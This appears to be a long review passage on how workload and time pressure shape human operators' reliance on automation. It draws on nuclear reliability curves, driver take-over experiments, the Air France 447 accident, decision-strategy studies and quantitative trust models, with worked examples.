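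Sebok and Wickens (2017), in *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction*, built models around two ideas. The "lumberjack analogy" compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. A higher degree of automation helps more in routine work but hurts more when the automation fails. The degree rises when automation does more of the work, or when it moves from describing a situation to deciding and acting. A "black swan" is a rare failure that nobody expects. As automation becomes more reliable, failures become rarer, and operators expect them less and look for them less often.

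The lumberjack idea is based on a meta-analysis of 16 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues. In them, a higher degree of automation was associated with better routine performance, worse performance when the automation failed, and poorer awareness of the situation. Wickens cautions that the loss of awareness was statistically significant but weak, and that its correlation with performance doesn't prove it caused the poor response to failures.

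Sebok and Wickens report a validation for each of their three models:

| System | What the model predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight management computers | Which of three designs would cause pilots fewer problems | Same ranking as experts expected |
| Robotic arm | How badly people would handle a failure under three degrees of automation | Correlation of 0.97 with the observed results |
| Control of a spacecraft's air supply | Mean time to detect and repair a fault in four conditions | Correlations of 0.99 for detection and 0.88 for repair |

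These results support the order of the predictions more than their size. Doubling every predicted time would not change the correlation. With four averages, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the one for repair times is not significant. Three designs would also come out in the expected order by chance one time in six.

The model for the air supply comes from S-PRINT, a tool built for NASA to predict how astronauts cope when an automation failure suddenly raises their workload. In *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, Sebok, Wickens and Sargent explain how it calculates the extra time people need when a failure occurs. It assigns penalties for a high degree of automation, high reliability and the absence of an alert, adds them with equal weight, and lengthens the operator's task times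 accordingly. The alert penalty applies, for example, when a display keeps showing data from a broken sensor, but not when it goes blank, because operators can see at once that data is missing but have to discover that a plausible number is wrong. The equal weights are an assumption, and a missing alert could matter far more than the other two factors in a fast process.

### The human cognitive reliability curve

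Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants need a probability that the operators will respond in time. G. W. Hannaman and colleagues proposed a way to calculate it in 1984, the human cognitive reliability correlation, using data from simulated control rooms. The probability of no response within the available time t is

$$P = \exp\left\{-\left[\frac{t/T_{1/2} - B}{A}\right]^{C}\right\}$$

T½ is the median response time, by which half of crews have responded. The ratio t/T½ is the inverse of the earlier time ratio, with the median as the time required, so larger values mean less time pressure.

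The constants A, B and C depend on what kind of thinking the task needs. They follow a model by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished skill-based behaviour, which is practised and nearly automatic, from rule-based behaviour, which follows a known procedure, and knowledge-based behaviour, in which people reason from their understanding of the system because no procedure fits. People can move between these levels, and He and Söffker (2023), in *Quantification of human behavior levels by extending Rasmussen’s SRK model*, study how time pressure and training affect the switching. With the standard constants, the formula gives these results:

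| Task | A | B | C | No response when t = T½ | No response when t = 2T½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised (skill-based) | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 50% | 1.8% |
| Known procedure (rule-based) | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 50% | 12% |
| Unfamiliar (knowledge-based) | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50% | 19% |

When the time available equals the median response time for a task, the probability that a crew fails to respond in time is 50%, by definition. Doubling the time cuts this probability to 1.8% for a practised task, but only to almost one in five for an unfamiliar one. The crew would need five times the median to reach 1.8% on the unfamiliar task. Response times to unfamiliar problems vary more, so some crews take far longer than the typical one.

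In one worked example, a reactor fails to shut down automatically and the crew has 79 seconds to do it by hand. The median response takes 25 seconds, which the analyst raises by 28% to 32 seconds to allow for stress. The available time is then 2.47 times the median, and the curve for practised responses gives a 0.3% chance that the crew does not respond in time. If the crew had to work out the response for themselves, the chance would be 13% with the same median, and 39% if the median doubled to 64 seconds. An unforeseen event can therefore raise the risk both by increasing the median response time and by making response times more variable.

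Critics have several objections to the method. The rules for classifying a task leave room for judgement, and a wrong classification can change the result by a factor of a hundred or more. At three times the median, for example, the formula gives 0.03% for a practised task and 8% for an unfamiliar one. The result is also very sensitive to the estimated median. The same curves cover crews who never notice a signal and crews who notice it but respond slowly, although these are different processes. The data came from the nuclear industry, so there is little reason to trust the numbers in a cockpit or a car.

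The curve also leaves out misdiagnosis, so a crew that quickly takes the wrong action counts as having responded. And an analyst can't measure the median response to an event that nobody has thought of. The formula is useful for showing why extra time helps less in an unfamiliar task, but its percentages shouldn't guide decisions about unforeseen events.

### Requests to take over a car

Studies of automated driving measure more directly what people leave out when time is short. When the automation reaches a limit, the car requests that the driver take over, and the range of its sensors restricts how early the request can come. *Take over!*, a 2013 paper by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, reports an experiment that compared requests made 5 and 7 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle.

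The participants, all BMW employees, sat in a driving simulator while the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. They worked on a visual task on a screen, and the experimenters had told them that they did not need to monitor the automation unless it signalled them to take over. A car in front then changed lanes and revealed an accident, and a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. The accident was 167 metres away when the warning came 5 seconds ahead, and 233 metres away when it came 7 seconds ahead. The driver could brake or move into the empty middle lane. A comparison group drove the whole route by hand and met the same accident without a warning tone.

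| | 5-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed after a take-over | 15 | 13 |
| Mean time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean peak acceleration after a take-over | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Mean peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with the shorter warning responded sooner but glanced in the mirrors less often and made fewer shoulder checks before changing lanes. Even with 7 seconds of warning, only a minority looked over their shoulder. Gold and colleagues point out that a vehicle in the blind spot could have led to collisions in both groups. These drivers had seen nothing of the traffic behind them, so mirror and shoulder checks were their main way to find out whether the lane was free.

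The drivers with more time spent only part of it looking. Those who braked began about one second later than drivers in the 5-second group, which left them about one extra second for the manoeuvre. Drivers braked more often when the warning was shorter. Gold and colleagues interpret this as a sign of insufficient time, since slowing down gives a driver longer to decide. Three drivers in the 5-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

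Peak acceleration shows how close a manoeuvre came to the limit of the tyres' grip. The two take-over groups did not differ significantly on this measure, but both reached much higher values than manual drivers with the same warning time. Drivers who took over with 7 seconds' warning also reached higher values than manual drivers with 5, so the two extra seconds did not make up for not having been driving beforehand.

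The groups were small, the participants were 28 years old on average, and the study predates the automated cars now on the road. The participants had also practised responding to the tone, which made it easy to notice that they needed to take over. When automation fails without a warning, drivers first have to discover this themselves. In later studies, most drivers switched off the automation about 3 to 6 seconds after a request, though the time depended on the situation and on what they had been doing. They may have done so before they understood the traffic around them.

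### The timeline of Air France 447

In the cockpit of flight 447, the warnings were plentiful but did not identify the problem. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots had the controls. One flew the aircraft while the other was responsible for identifying faults. BEA reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders:

| Time (UTC) | Seconds since autopilot loss | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying takes over and raises the nose. |
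| 2:10:16 | 11 | The other pilot calls out the loss of the speeds. |
| 2:10:18–25 | 13–20 | He reads out fault messages. |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. |
| 2:10:50 | 45 | He begins calling the captain. |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | A continuous stall warning begins. |
| about 2:11:06 | 61 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. |
| about 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns. The stall warning stops within seconds. |
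| 2:14:28 | 263 | The recording ends. |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Flight 447 was cruising near its altitude limit, where the margin before a stall is small. The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed while losing speed. Within about a minute, it had left the range in which it could fly safely. BEA writes that every passing second called for a firmer correction. The crew also had less and less time to make it.

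The 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning were probably not enough to find the cause. The fault messages did not identify it, so the seven seconds spent reading them could not have revealed it. An alert tone sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds, and the pilot who was looking for the fault stopped for twelve seconds to deal with the climb.

Comparing the speed displays would not have shown the pilots which speed was correct either. The left display was correct after about half a minute, but no message confirmed this. The other pilot then switched the right display to the backup source, apparently to give his colleague a valid reading. According to the BEA, this kept the wrong speed on that display for longer, because its original source was about to recover. The backup source used the same probes as the standby instrument, so two of the three displays now depended on the same faulty measurement.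 A crew that trusted the majority could have chosen the wrong speed.

The pilots had enough information to stop the climb. The instruments showed that the nose was high and the altitude increasing, and the pilot who was not flying noticed. He told his colleague to descend. BEA considers his instructions imprecise but sufficient for managing the situation in the short term. His colleague lowered the nose, though not enough to end the climb. The aircraft would have stayed nearly level with very little input, and holding it there would have given the crew more time to find the fault.

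The evidence for a stall became stronger once the continuous warning began. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, the aircraft started to shake, and from about 2:11:06 the three speed displays agreed for roughly half a minute. Neither pilot mentioned a stall. BEA suggests that the pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since pilots can mistake the shaking for a sign of high speed. He may also have relied on the flight director, a display aid that shows the pilot which way to steer. It had disappeared when the speed readings failed, then came back with a cue to raise the nose. Pilots are supposed to switch it off as part of the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but the crew hadn't started that procedure.

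The warnings later became misleading. The stall warning stopped when the recorded speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. When the pilot flying lowered the nose about half a minute later, the speeds became valid and the warning returned. Someone relying on the alarm could have concluded that lowering the nose, the correct response, was making things worse. The captain had even less information, having missed the start of these events.

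In hindsight, the few useful readings are easy to pick out from everything else the crew saw and heard. BEA found that crews on other flights that lost their speed readings in cruise had not applied the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. It concluded that pilots need enough practice to call for the unreliable-airspeed procedure as soon as they notice a speed problem, without first working out its cause. This would cut most of the time needed for diagnosis, but only for faults that crews can recognise from their first symptoms.

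## How people gather information when time is short

The pilots of flight 447 had more readings in front of them than they could interpret in the time available. Any operator in a hurry has to choose what to look at and when to stop looking and act. Looking takes time that the operator could use for something else.

### When a check is worth its time

Suppose an aid makes a recommendation, and the operator can either accept it or spend t seconds checking it. The aid is wrong with probability 1 − r. In that case the check catches the error with probability q and avoids a loss L. If the aid is right, the check still leads the operator to reject its advice with probability h, at a cost K. Each second is worth c to the operator's other work. The check then pays if

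$$(1-r)\,q\,L - r\,h\,K > c\,t$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check takes 20 seconds, catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of good advice. Missing an error loses 100 points and rejecting good advice loses 20. If the aid is right 95% of the time, a check gains an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 points from errors caught and loses 0.95 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.38 points from good advice rejected. The net gain is 3.62 points for 20 seconds, so checking is worthwhile if a second is worth less than 0.181 points. If the aid is right only 80% of the time, the net gain is 15.68 points and the threshold rises to 0.784 points per second.

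As in the earlier queueing models, a longer queue raises c. If each case, including the current one, loses 0.05 points per second, the operator should check the 95% aid only when there are three or fewer cases, and the 80% aid only when there are fifteen or fewer. An observer would see the operator correctly stop checking as the queue grew.

To decide well whether to check the aid, an operator needs a fair idea of how often it is wrong in cases like this one, how good their own checks are, how much harm each kind of error does, and what else they could do with the time. In this example, overestimating the aid loses more points than underestimating it. At c = 0.3, an operator who believes that r is 0.95 when it is really 0.8 skips a check that would have gained 9.68 points, after subtracting the value of the time it takes. An operator who believes that r is 0.8 when it is really 0.95 carries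 out a check that loses 2.38 points.

The operator may also lose less from an error than the organisation does. If the organisation loses 100 points from a missed error but the operator loses only 10, and K stays at 20, checking the 95% aid benefits the operator only while c is below 0.001. The operator would then stop checking under almost any workload, even though checking would still benefit the organisation for c up to 0.181.

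At c = 0.2, the 20-second check of the 95% aid is no longer worthwhile, but a shorter one may be. A 10-second check that still caught 60% of errors would be worthwhile, since it remains so up to c = 0.262, but one that caught only 30% would not, since its limit is 0.112. With these numbers, checking an aid that is right more than 99.5% of the time does more harm than good even when the operator has time to spare, because the harm from rejecting good advice outweighs the benefit of catching errors.

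*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes similar models of how people supervise automation, in which people weigh the value of checking an aid against the time and effort it takes. Some theorists conclude that it is adaptive to check a reliable aid less, even though this means accepting some of its rare errors. In the paper's experiment, 193 people chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice that was correct on 65% or 90% of them. Half of the participants also saw how the aid had calculated its scores. This information removed the additional underreliance that came with the 65% aid, but did not reduce overreliance on the 90% aid. The second result is a little surprising, because information that makes errors easier to find should make more checks worthwhile.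 Perhaps people who expected good advice didn't look at the explanation closely enough to benefit.

### How often to look at a running process

An operator supervising a process must repeatedly decide when to check it again. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, gave a procedure for finding the interval between checks that maximises a payoff. It assumes that at each check the supervisor resets the controls using the best information available. The procedure uses Bayesian preposterior analysis, which means working out the value of a reading before taking it. The supervisor considers the action each possible reading would lead to and the resulting payoff, then averages the payoffs, weighted by how likely each reading is.

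A simpler calculation, not Sheridan's own, shows how the wait depends on workload. Suppose the process drifts after each look, so that after τ seconds it is losing aτ points per second, and each look costs k points of the operator's time. Looking every T seconds then costs aT/2 + k/T points per second on average, which is lowest at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{a}}$$

With a = 0.01 and k = 2, the operator should look every 20 seconds. If other work quadruples the loss from each look, the best interval doubles to 40 seconds. The operator should therefore look less often under load, but the interval should grow by a smaller factor than the loss.

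People don't follow such a policy exactly. Sheridan and Rouse had people predict a randomly fluctuating signal at their own pace and compared their choices with the optimal strategy. One consistent departure was that people tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when a long one was best. An operator with the same habit would look too often in quiet periods and could drop some of those looks under load without losing anything.

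Researchers often call operators complacent when they monitor automation too little, but complacency is hard to show. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out that a missed failure doesn't prove it, because even someone who looks at exactly the right intervals will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. A researcher therefore has to show that the operator looked less often than the best policy required.

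Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built such a standard for a flight simulation in which people did several tasks, one of them automated. They applied it to data from earlier experiments. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had monitored it less efficiently than other participants, but they improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this doesn't fit with complacency as the explanation.

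In their model, the best way to sample was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This can be consistent with the idea that reliable automation needs fewer checks. In the example with the 20-second check, reliability changes the decision only when the value of a second lies between the two limits. At c = 0.1, the operator should check both the 95% aid and the 80% aid every time.

### Three responses to a deadline

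People who have too little time to look at everything can work faster, look at less, or change how they decide. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, studied these responses with a computer simulation and two experiments.

The simulation compared ten strategies for choosing between two, five or eight options, each described by several attributes of differing importance. Payne and colleagues broke every strategy into elementary operations, such as reading a value, comparing two values or adding them, and represented time pressure as a limit on the number of operations. The full procedure multiplies every value by the importance of its attribute and adds up the results for each option. They scored a strategy 1 if it chose as well as the full procedure without a limit, and 0 if it did no better than random choice.

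The table gives results for four of the strategies when one attribute tended to matter much more than the others and when all were about equally important.

| Strategy | Mean operations, no limit | One attribute dominates, no limit | One attribute dominates, 50 operations | Similar importance, no limit | Similar importance, 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh and add everything | 160 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
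| Add everything, ignore importance | 85 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Take the best option on the most important attribute | 60 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Eliminate weak options, starting with the most important attribute | 88 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The full procedure does badly under the tightest limit because it evaluates each option completely before starting on the next. When time runs out, it selects the best option so far and may not have examined the others at all. Elimination, by contrast, starts by checking one attribute of every option. Similarly, an operator with four possible explanations for a fault might do better to check the most informative reading for each than to investigate the first one thoroughly.

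Payne and colleagues then observed what people do. In their first experiment, 16 students chose among four gambles, each with four possible payoffs of up to $9.99. Boxes on a computer screen hid the payoffs and their probabilities, and a box opened only while the cursor was on it, so the computer could record what people looked at and for how long. At the end, each student played one of their chosen gambles for money. Half of the 40 choices had no time limit, and half had a limit of 15 seconds. In pilot studies, people had taken about 50 seconds with no limit. Another ten students did the same task with a 25-second limit.

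| | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit (second group) | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Time per box | 0.67 s | 0.49 s | 0.65 s | 0.56 s |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Search index (−1 = by attribute, +1 = by option) | −0.22 | −0.28 | about 0 | about 0 |

With 25 seconds, people clearly worked faster, and there were weak signs that they concentrated on the most important information. With 15 seconds, they did both and also searched more by attribute. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then become selective, and change strategy only when that isn't enough.

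The evidence for a fixed order is weak. It comes from comparing two small groups, and the shift in the search index under the 15-second limit narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level, although people did divide their time between attributes significantly less evenly. Speeding up was also never the main way people saved time. Even with the 25-second limit, they spent only 14% less time on each box but opened 38% fewer boxes. Payne and colleagues use "filtration" to mean a shift towards important information, so the term doesn't cover people who simply look at less of everything.

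The structure of the problem also changed how people searched much more than time pressure did. When one outcome was far more likely than the others, the index in the first experiment moved from −0.12 to −0.37, about four times the change the deadline caused.

People needed practice to use their time well. In the first 20 choices, the 15-second limit cut decision quality from 0.63 to 0.33, on the scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the best expected payoff. In the last 20, quality was about the same with the limit (0.63) as without it (0.61). An operator who faces time pressure only in rare emergencies doesn't get this practice.

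Deadlines also differ from a steady cost of delay, which is closer to c in the rule for a single check. *When time is money* reports two experiments in which delay had this kind of cost. People generally adapted to it, but they earned less when the goal was to choose accurately than when it was to save effort. A plausible reason is that aiming for accuracy made them deliberate longer than the better choices were worth. An employer who tells busy operators to put accuracy first could cause the same problem, unless the employer values the extra accuracy more than the lost time.

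### Acting, asking or waiting

In the gambling task, nothing gets worse while people think, but a fault in a control room may get worse every second or clear up by itself. The operator can act, gather information or wait. In 1988 the commander of the US Navy ship Vincennes faced the same choice when an unidentified aircraft approached. He might have learned what it was by waiting, but that would have increased the danger if the aircraft was hostile. He shot it down, which turned out to be the wrong decision.

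Kerstholt (1992), in *Decision making in a dynamic task environment*, uses this case to introduce two Dutch experiments, each with 20 people. Participants watched a graph of an imaginary runner's fitness, which started at 100 and could fall to 0, when the runner collapsed. Two thirds of the declines were harmless and reversed on their own, usually at about 48. The others came from dehydration, overheating or strain on the heart, each of which needed a different treatment. Participants could pay to ask about each cause. An exact measurement took 4 seconds. Asking how the runner felt took 2 seconds, but the answers were useless until fitness had dropped to about 60.

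The fitness level fell by 0.5, 1 or 2 points per second. Kerstholt estimated from a pilot study that a request takes 5 seconds and a treatment takes 10, so a participant needs 25 seconds to ask about all three causes and give a treatment. With the slowest decline, participants can safely wait until fitness reaches 25 to ask, since they still have 50 seconds and most declines will have reversed by then. With the fastest decline, they have only 12.5 seconds left at that level, too little for even one request and a treatment. People should therefore ask earlier when fitness declines faster, even though they'll pay for more questions about harmless declines.

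In the first experiment, participants first asked for information at about the same level of fitness, however fast it was declining. Kerstholt suspected that the incentive was the reason. A bonus of 50 guilders went to the person who lost the least time, which rewarded gambling on a natural recovery. In the second experiment, participants paid 5 guilders for each collapse and 0.25 or 0.50 for each piece of information, and received 2.50 for a correct action. This time they asked earlier when fitness declined faster, but not early enough.

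| Decline per second | Time from 50 to collapse | Runners saved, experiment 1 | Runners saved, experiment 2 | From information to treatment, experiment 1 | From information to treatment, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 100 s | 95% | 97% | 12.7 s | 13.3 s |
| 1 point | 50 s | 88% | 87% | 11.0 s | 9.5 s |
| 2 points | 25 s | 78% | 76% | 7.8 s | 8.7 s |

People worked faster under pressure and calculated the size of the treatment no less accurately. Most runners collapsed because participants had started asking for information too late. With the fastest decline in the second experiment, participants lost 1.18 guilders on average. Kerstholt calculated an expected loss of 0.17 guilders for someone who asked for an exact measurement at 75, 50 and 25.

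The participants didn't know how many declines were harmless, and they got no feedback on their payoff, so they had little chance to find the better strategy. But many operators are in the same position. If most alarms clear by themselves, waiting looks sensible each time, and the operator may not find out how much time it uses up until an alarm is real and the process is fast.

### When to stop looking

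An operator gathering information has to decide when they have enough. In accumulation models, evidence arrives as a stream of noisy samples that favour one answer or the other. The operator keeps a running total and chooses an answer once the total reaches a decision threshold. A lower threshold makes decisions faster but less accurate.

In *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior*, Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch calculated the best stopping rule for a choice between two items, such as an apple and a donut. At every moment in their model, the person can choose an item, keep looking at the same one, or switch attention to the other. Each second of deliberation reduces the person's net reward, and switching reduces it further. When each second reduces the reward by more, it's best to stop with less evidence. The same is true when the evidence is noisier,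 because each second then provides less information. A blurred image could therefore be a reason for an operator to stop checking sooner, even though the decision would remain more uncertain.

The best threshold also falls as a decision goes on, because the person doesn't know at the start how difficult the choice will be. If a lot of time has passed without a clear winner, the choice is probably close, and more time is unlikely to help much. A deadline is another reason to lower the threshold, since an operator still waiting for strong evidence when time runs out has to guess or give no answer.

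Advice that arrives before the evidence can act as a head start towards one answer. Suppose an operator chooses between two answers that are equally likely beforehand, and knows that the aid is right with probability r. Measured as the logarithm of the odds, the operator's belief in the advice begins at

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

For r = 0.9, the total starts at 2.20. An operator who wants to be 95% certain accepts the advice if the total reaches 2.94 and rejects it if the total reaches −2.94. The evidence therefore has to add only 0.75 to confirm the advice, but subtract 5.14 to overturn it.

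The next table shows the results for an operator who weighs everything correctly. The rate at which evidence arrives is an invented value, set so that an operator without advice takes 10 seconds on average to reach 95% certainty.

| Certainty required | Mean time without advice | Mean time with advice | Share of wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 17.0 s | 10.4 s | 9% |
| 95% | 10.0 s | 3.4 s | 47% |
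| 90% | 6.6 s | 0 s | 100% |

An operator who requires 95% certainty cuts the time by two thirds and is right in 95% of cases, but accepts almost half of the aid's errors. If pressure lowers the requirement to 90%, the advice alone is enough, so the operator doesn't look at the evidence. When the threshold is close to the aid's reliability, a small change in the threshold can therefore greatly change how much the operator checks. Researchers have used accumulation models to study reliance, estimating thresholds and starting points from people's decisions.

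### When shortcuts fail

A heuristic is a simplified rule that ignores some of the information. One heuristic, choosing by the most important attribute, did much worse in the simulation when the other attributes were about as important.

Heuristics can also fail when the set has no dominated options, which are options that another option at least matches on every attribute and beats on at least one. When the attributes were similarly important and there was no time limit, adding up the values without weighting them scored 0.89 if the sets could include dominated options, but 0.41 if they couldn't. The score for comparing options in pairs and keeping the one that wins on more attributes fell from 0.62 to 0.07, hardly better than chance. The score for choosing by the most important attribute barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. An aid that gives the operator a shortlist may remove dominated options,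 which are easy to reject. The operator then has fewer options to compare, but a shortcut that worked on the full list may no longer work on the shortlist.

Accepting an aid's advice without checking it is a heuristic. It does little harm if errors are rare, minor and spread evenly across cases, but it can fail badly if they are concentrated in a few unusual ones. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time overall but only half the time in the 1% of cases that are unfamiliar. With the values from the first example, a 20-second check of an unfamiliar case is worthwhile while c is below 1.99, compared with 0.181 for a case of average reliability. Even if the operator is half as likely to catch an error in an unfamiliar case, the limit is 0.99. An operator who assumes average reliability in every case will therefore skip the most valuable checks.

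Limited attention makes this mistake more likely. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) models people who plan for different situations but can process only limited information. The model predicts that they will be unprepared for a situation that is improbable and calls for an action unrelated to what works in normal times, particularly when each person gains more from an action if others take it too. The paper's examples are a financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. A single operator may face the first two conditions without the third. Attending to rare failures seldom helps in an ordinary shift, and when one occurs, the response the operator has practised most may be wrong.

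## Where workload and time pressure enter models of reliance on automation

The rule for a single check gives the best choice for an operator who knows all the costs, whereas models of reliance are meant to predict what operators actually do. A model can represent a shortage of time as lost attention or as a willingness to decide on less evidence, and the two lead to different predictions about the same deadline.

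### Models without equations

Victor Riley's 1994 theory of operator reliance is a diagram in which arrows connect the factors that may affect whether people use automation, including workload, trust, risk, fatigue and operators' confidence in their own skill. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Riley explain why people may not hand over more work as they get busier. Deciding whether to use the automation and then setting it up also takes effort. If a pilot needs 20 seconds to program an autopilot that will save 15 seconds of work, a busy pilot should leave it off. Riley's diagram puts no numbers on its arrows, so it can't show at what workload this effort outweighs the help.

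Reliance can also change workload. Gegoff and colleagues point out that people tend to check an unreliable aid more, which can lengthen their decisions and raise the workload they report. Finding high workload and low reliance together therefore doesn't show that the workload came first.

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See model reliance as a sequence in which the operator's beliefs about what the automation can do shape trust, trust contributes to an intention, and the intention leads to action. Workload and time constraints can prevent an operator's actions from matching their trust. An operator may trust an autopilot fully but fly by hand because there is no time to engage it, or distrust an aid but follow it because there is no time to do anything else. Trust ratings should therefore predict reliance less well when operators are short of time.

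In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey use attention to explain both complacency and automation bias, which is letting the automation's advice replace a search for other information. Both can occur when the operator gives too little attention to the evidence that would reveal an error. Other tasks compete for that attention, so complacency should appear mainly when the operator has several things to do. The model also includes a feedback loop in which looking away seems safer each time the operator does it and nothing goes wrong.

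Attention in this model includes taking in information as well as looking at it. An operator may look at a reading that contradicts the aid and still not register it, so eye-movement records could show a check that had no effect. The model predicts that workload will increase missed errors, but not by how much.

### Extended decision field theory

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, expressed the sequence from belief to action in equations. They extended decision field theory, an accumulation model in which a person's attention moves between possible events as they compare two options.

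In their example, relying on the automation loses 500 points if the automation has a fault and gains 500 if a fault affects manual control. Taking manual control gains 200 points in the first case and loses 200 in the second. The automation looks 140 points better than manual control when the operator gives 40% of their attention to a possible automation fault, and 140 points worse when they give it 60%. The operator's preference therefore fluctuates as their attention shifts, even when nothing in the system changes.

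The original theory covers a single choice. An operator supervising a process chooses repeatedly, and each choice affects what they can observe next. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs that change with experience. Let C be the true capability of the automation and B the operator's belief about it. When the operator can observe the automation, the belief moves towards the truth:

$$B(n) = B(n-1) + \frac{1}{b_1}\,[\,C(n-1) - B(n-1)\,]$$

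The constant b₁ describes how well the display conveys capability. At b₁ = 1 the operator's belief catches up in one step, while at 100 the simulated operators could barely sense a gradual change. When the operator can't observe the automation, the belief drifts back towards its initial value instead:

$$B(n) = B(n-1) + \frac{1}{b_0}\,[\,B(0) - B(n-1)\,]$$

Operators can observe some types of automation without relying on them. Air traffic controllers can see how the radar is working even when they don't accept its information, but people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorting only by using it. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators returned to the automation sooner after a fault cleared if they could watch it while working by hand.

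The same equations describe the operator's belief about their own manual control. Trust T follows the belief about the automation, B_A, and self-confidence SC follows the belief about manual control, B_M:

$$T(n) = (1-s)\,T(n-1) + s\,B_A(n) + \varepsilon(n)$$

$$SC(n) = (1-s)\,SC(n-1) + s\,B_M(n) + \varepsilon(n)$$

The constant s sets how much weight new information gets, so a small s means that trust and self-confidence change slowly. The random term ε has standard deviation σ and covers everything else that influences them, including fluctuations in attention. Preference is the difference between the two:

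$$P(n) = T(n) - SC(n)$$

An operator using the automation switches to manual control when P falls below −θ, and one in manual control switches back to the automation when P rises above θ. Between these limits, the operator stays in the current mode.

Suppose an operator rates capability from 0 to 1 and starts with T = 1.0 and SC = 0.7, so P = 0.3. A fault then cuts the automation's capability to 0.1, while the operator's belief about manual control stays at 0.7. With a perfect display, no noise and s = 0.5, each step moves P halfway from its current value to 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6, so P falls to −0.15, −0.375, −0.49 and then −0.54. The table shows the step at which the operator abandons the automation, including for the two less transparent displays that Gao and Lee simulated.

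| Display | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.27 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (b₁ = 1) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 4 |
| Good (b₁ = 2) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 |
| Poor (b₁ = 10) | Step 7 | Step 11 | Step 22 |

### How a time limit changes switching

Time enters through the threshold:

$$\theta = f(L)\cdot\sigma_P$$

L is the time limit for the decision, f is a function that increases with L, and σ_P is the standard deviation of the noise in P, equal to √2 σ. A tighter limit lowers the threshold θ. In the example, lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the operator abandon the faulty automation at step 1 instead of step 4. With the poor display, the same change makes the operator abandon it 15 steps sooner. The model therefore predicts that time pressure shortens reliance on automation that has visibly failed, although people often expect hurried operators to rely on it more.

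The operator also returns to the automation sooner when θ is lower. Suppose the fault clears after step 4, when P is −0.54, and the perfect display shows this. P then climbs back towards 0.3. The operator returns three steps later with θ = 0.1 and five steps later with θ = 0.27. With θ = 0.5, the operator never returns without noise, because P can't otherwise rise above 0.3. A generous time limit can therefore reduce reliance on automation that works well.

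A lower threshold also causes more switches without good reason. If σ is 0.1 and the automation and manual control are equally good, P fluctuates around zero. It lies below −θ about 27% of the time when θ is 0.1, 5% when θ is 0.27 and 0.1% when θ is 0.5. As L approaches zero, the simulated operator switches almost constantly, which real operators can't do because switching takes time. The equations leave out the obstacle that Lee and See placed between trust and action.

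To predict that time pressure increases reliance, the model needs a further assumption, such as an initial bias towards the automation. Take a single choice in which the evidence favours neither option and P moves in small random steps from a starting value z. The probability of reaching θ before −θ is

$$\frac{\theta + z}{2\theta}$$

With z = 0.1, the operator chooses the automation 60% of the time when θ is 0.5, but 83% of the time when θ is 0.15. An operator with an equally strong bias towards manual control would choose the automation 40% and 17% of the time in the same two cases. If θ is 0.1 or less, either operator's bias alone determines the choice. The same deadline should therefore push people with opposite starting biases in opposite directions, and an average over both groups could show no effect.

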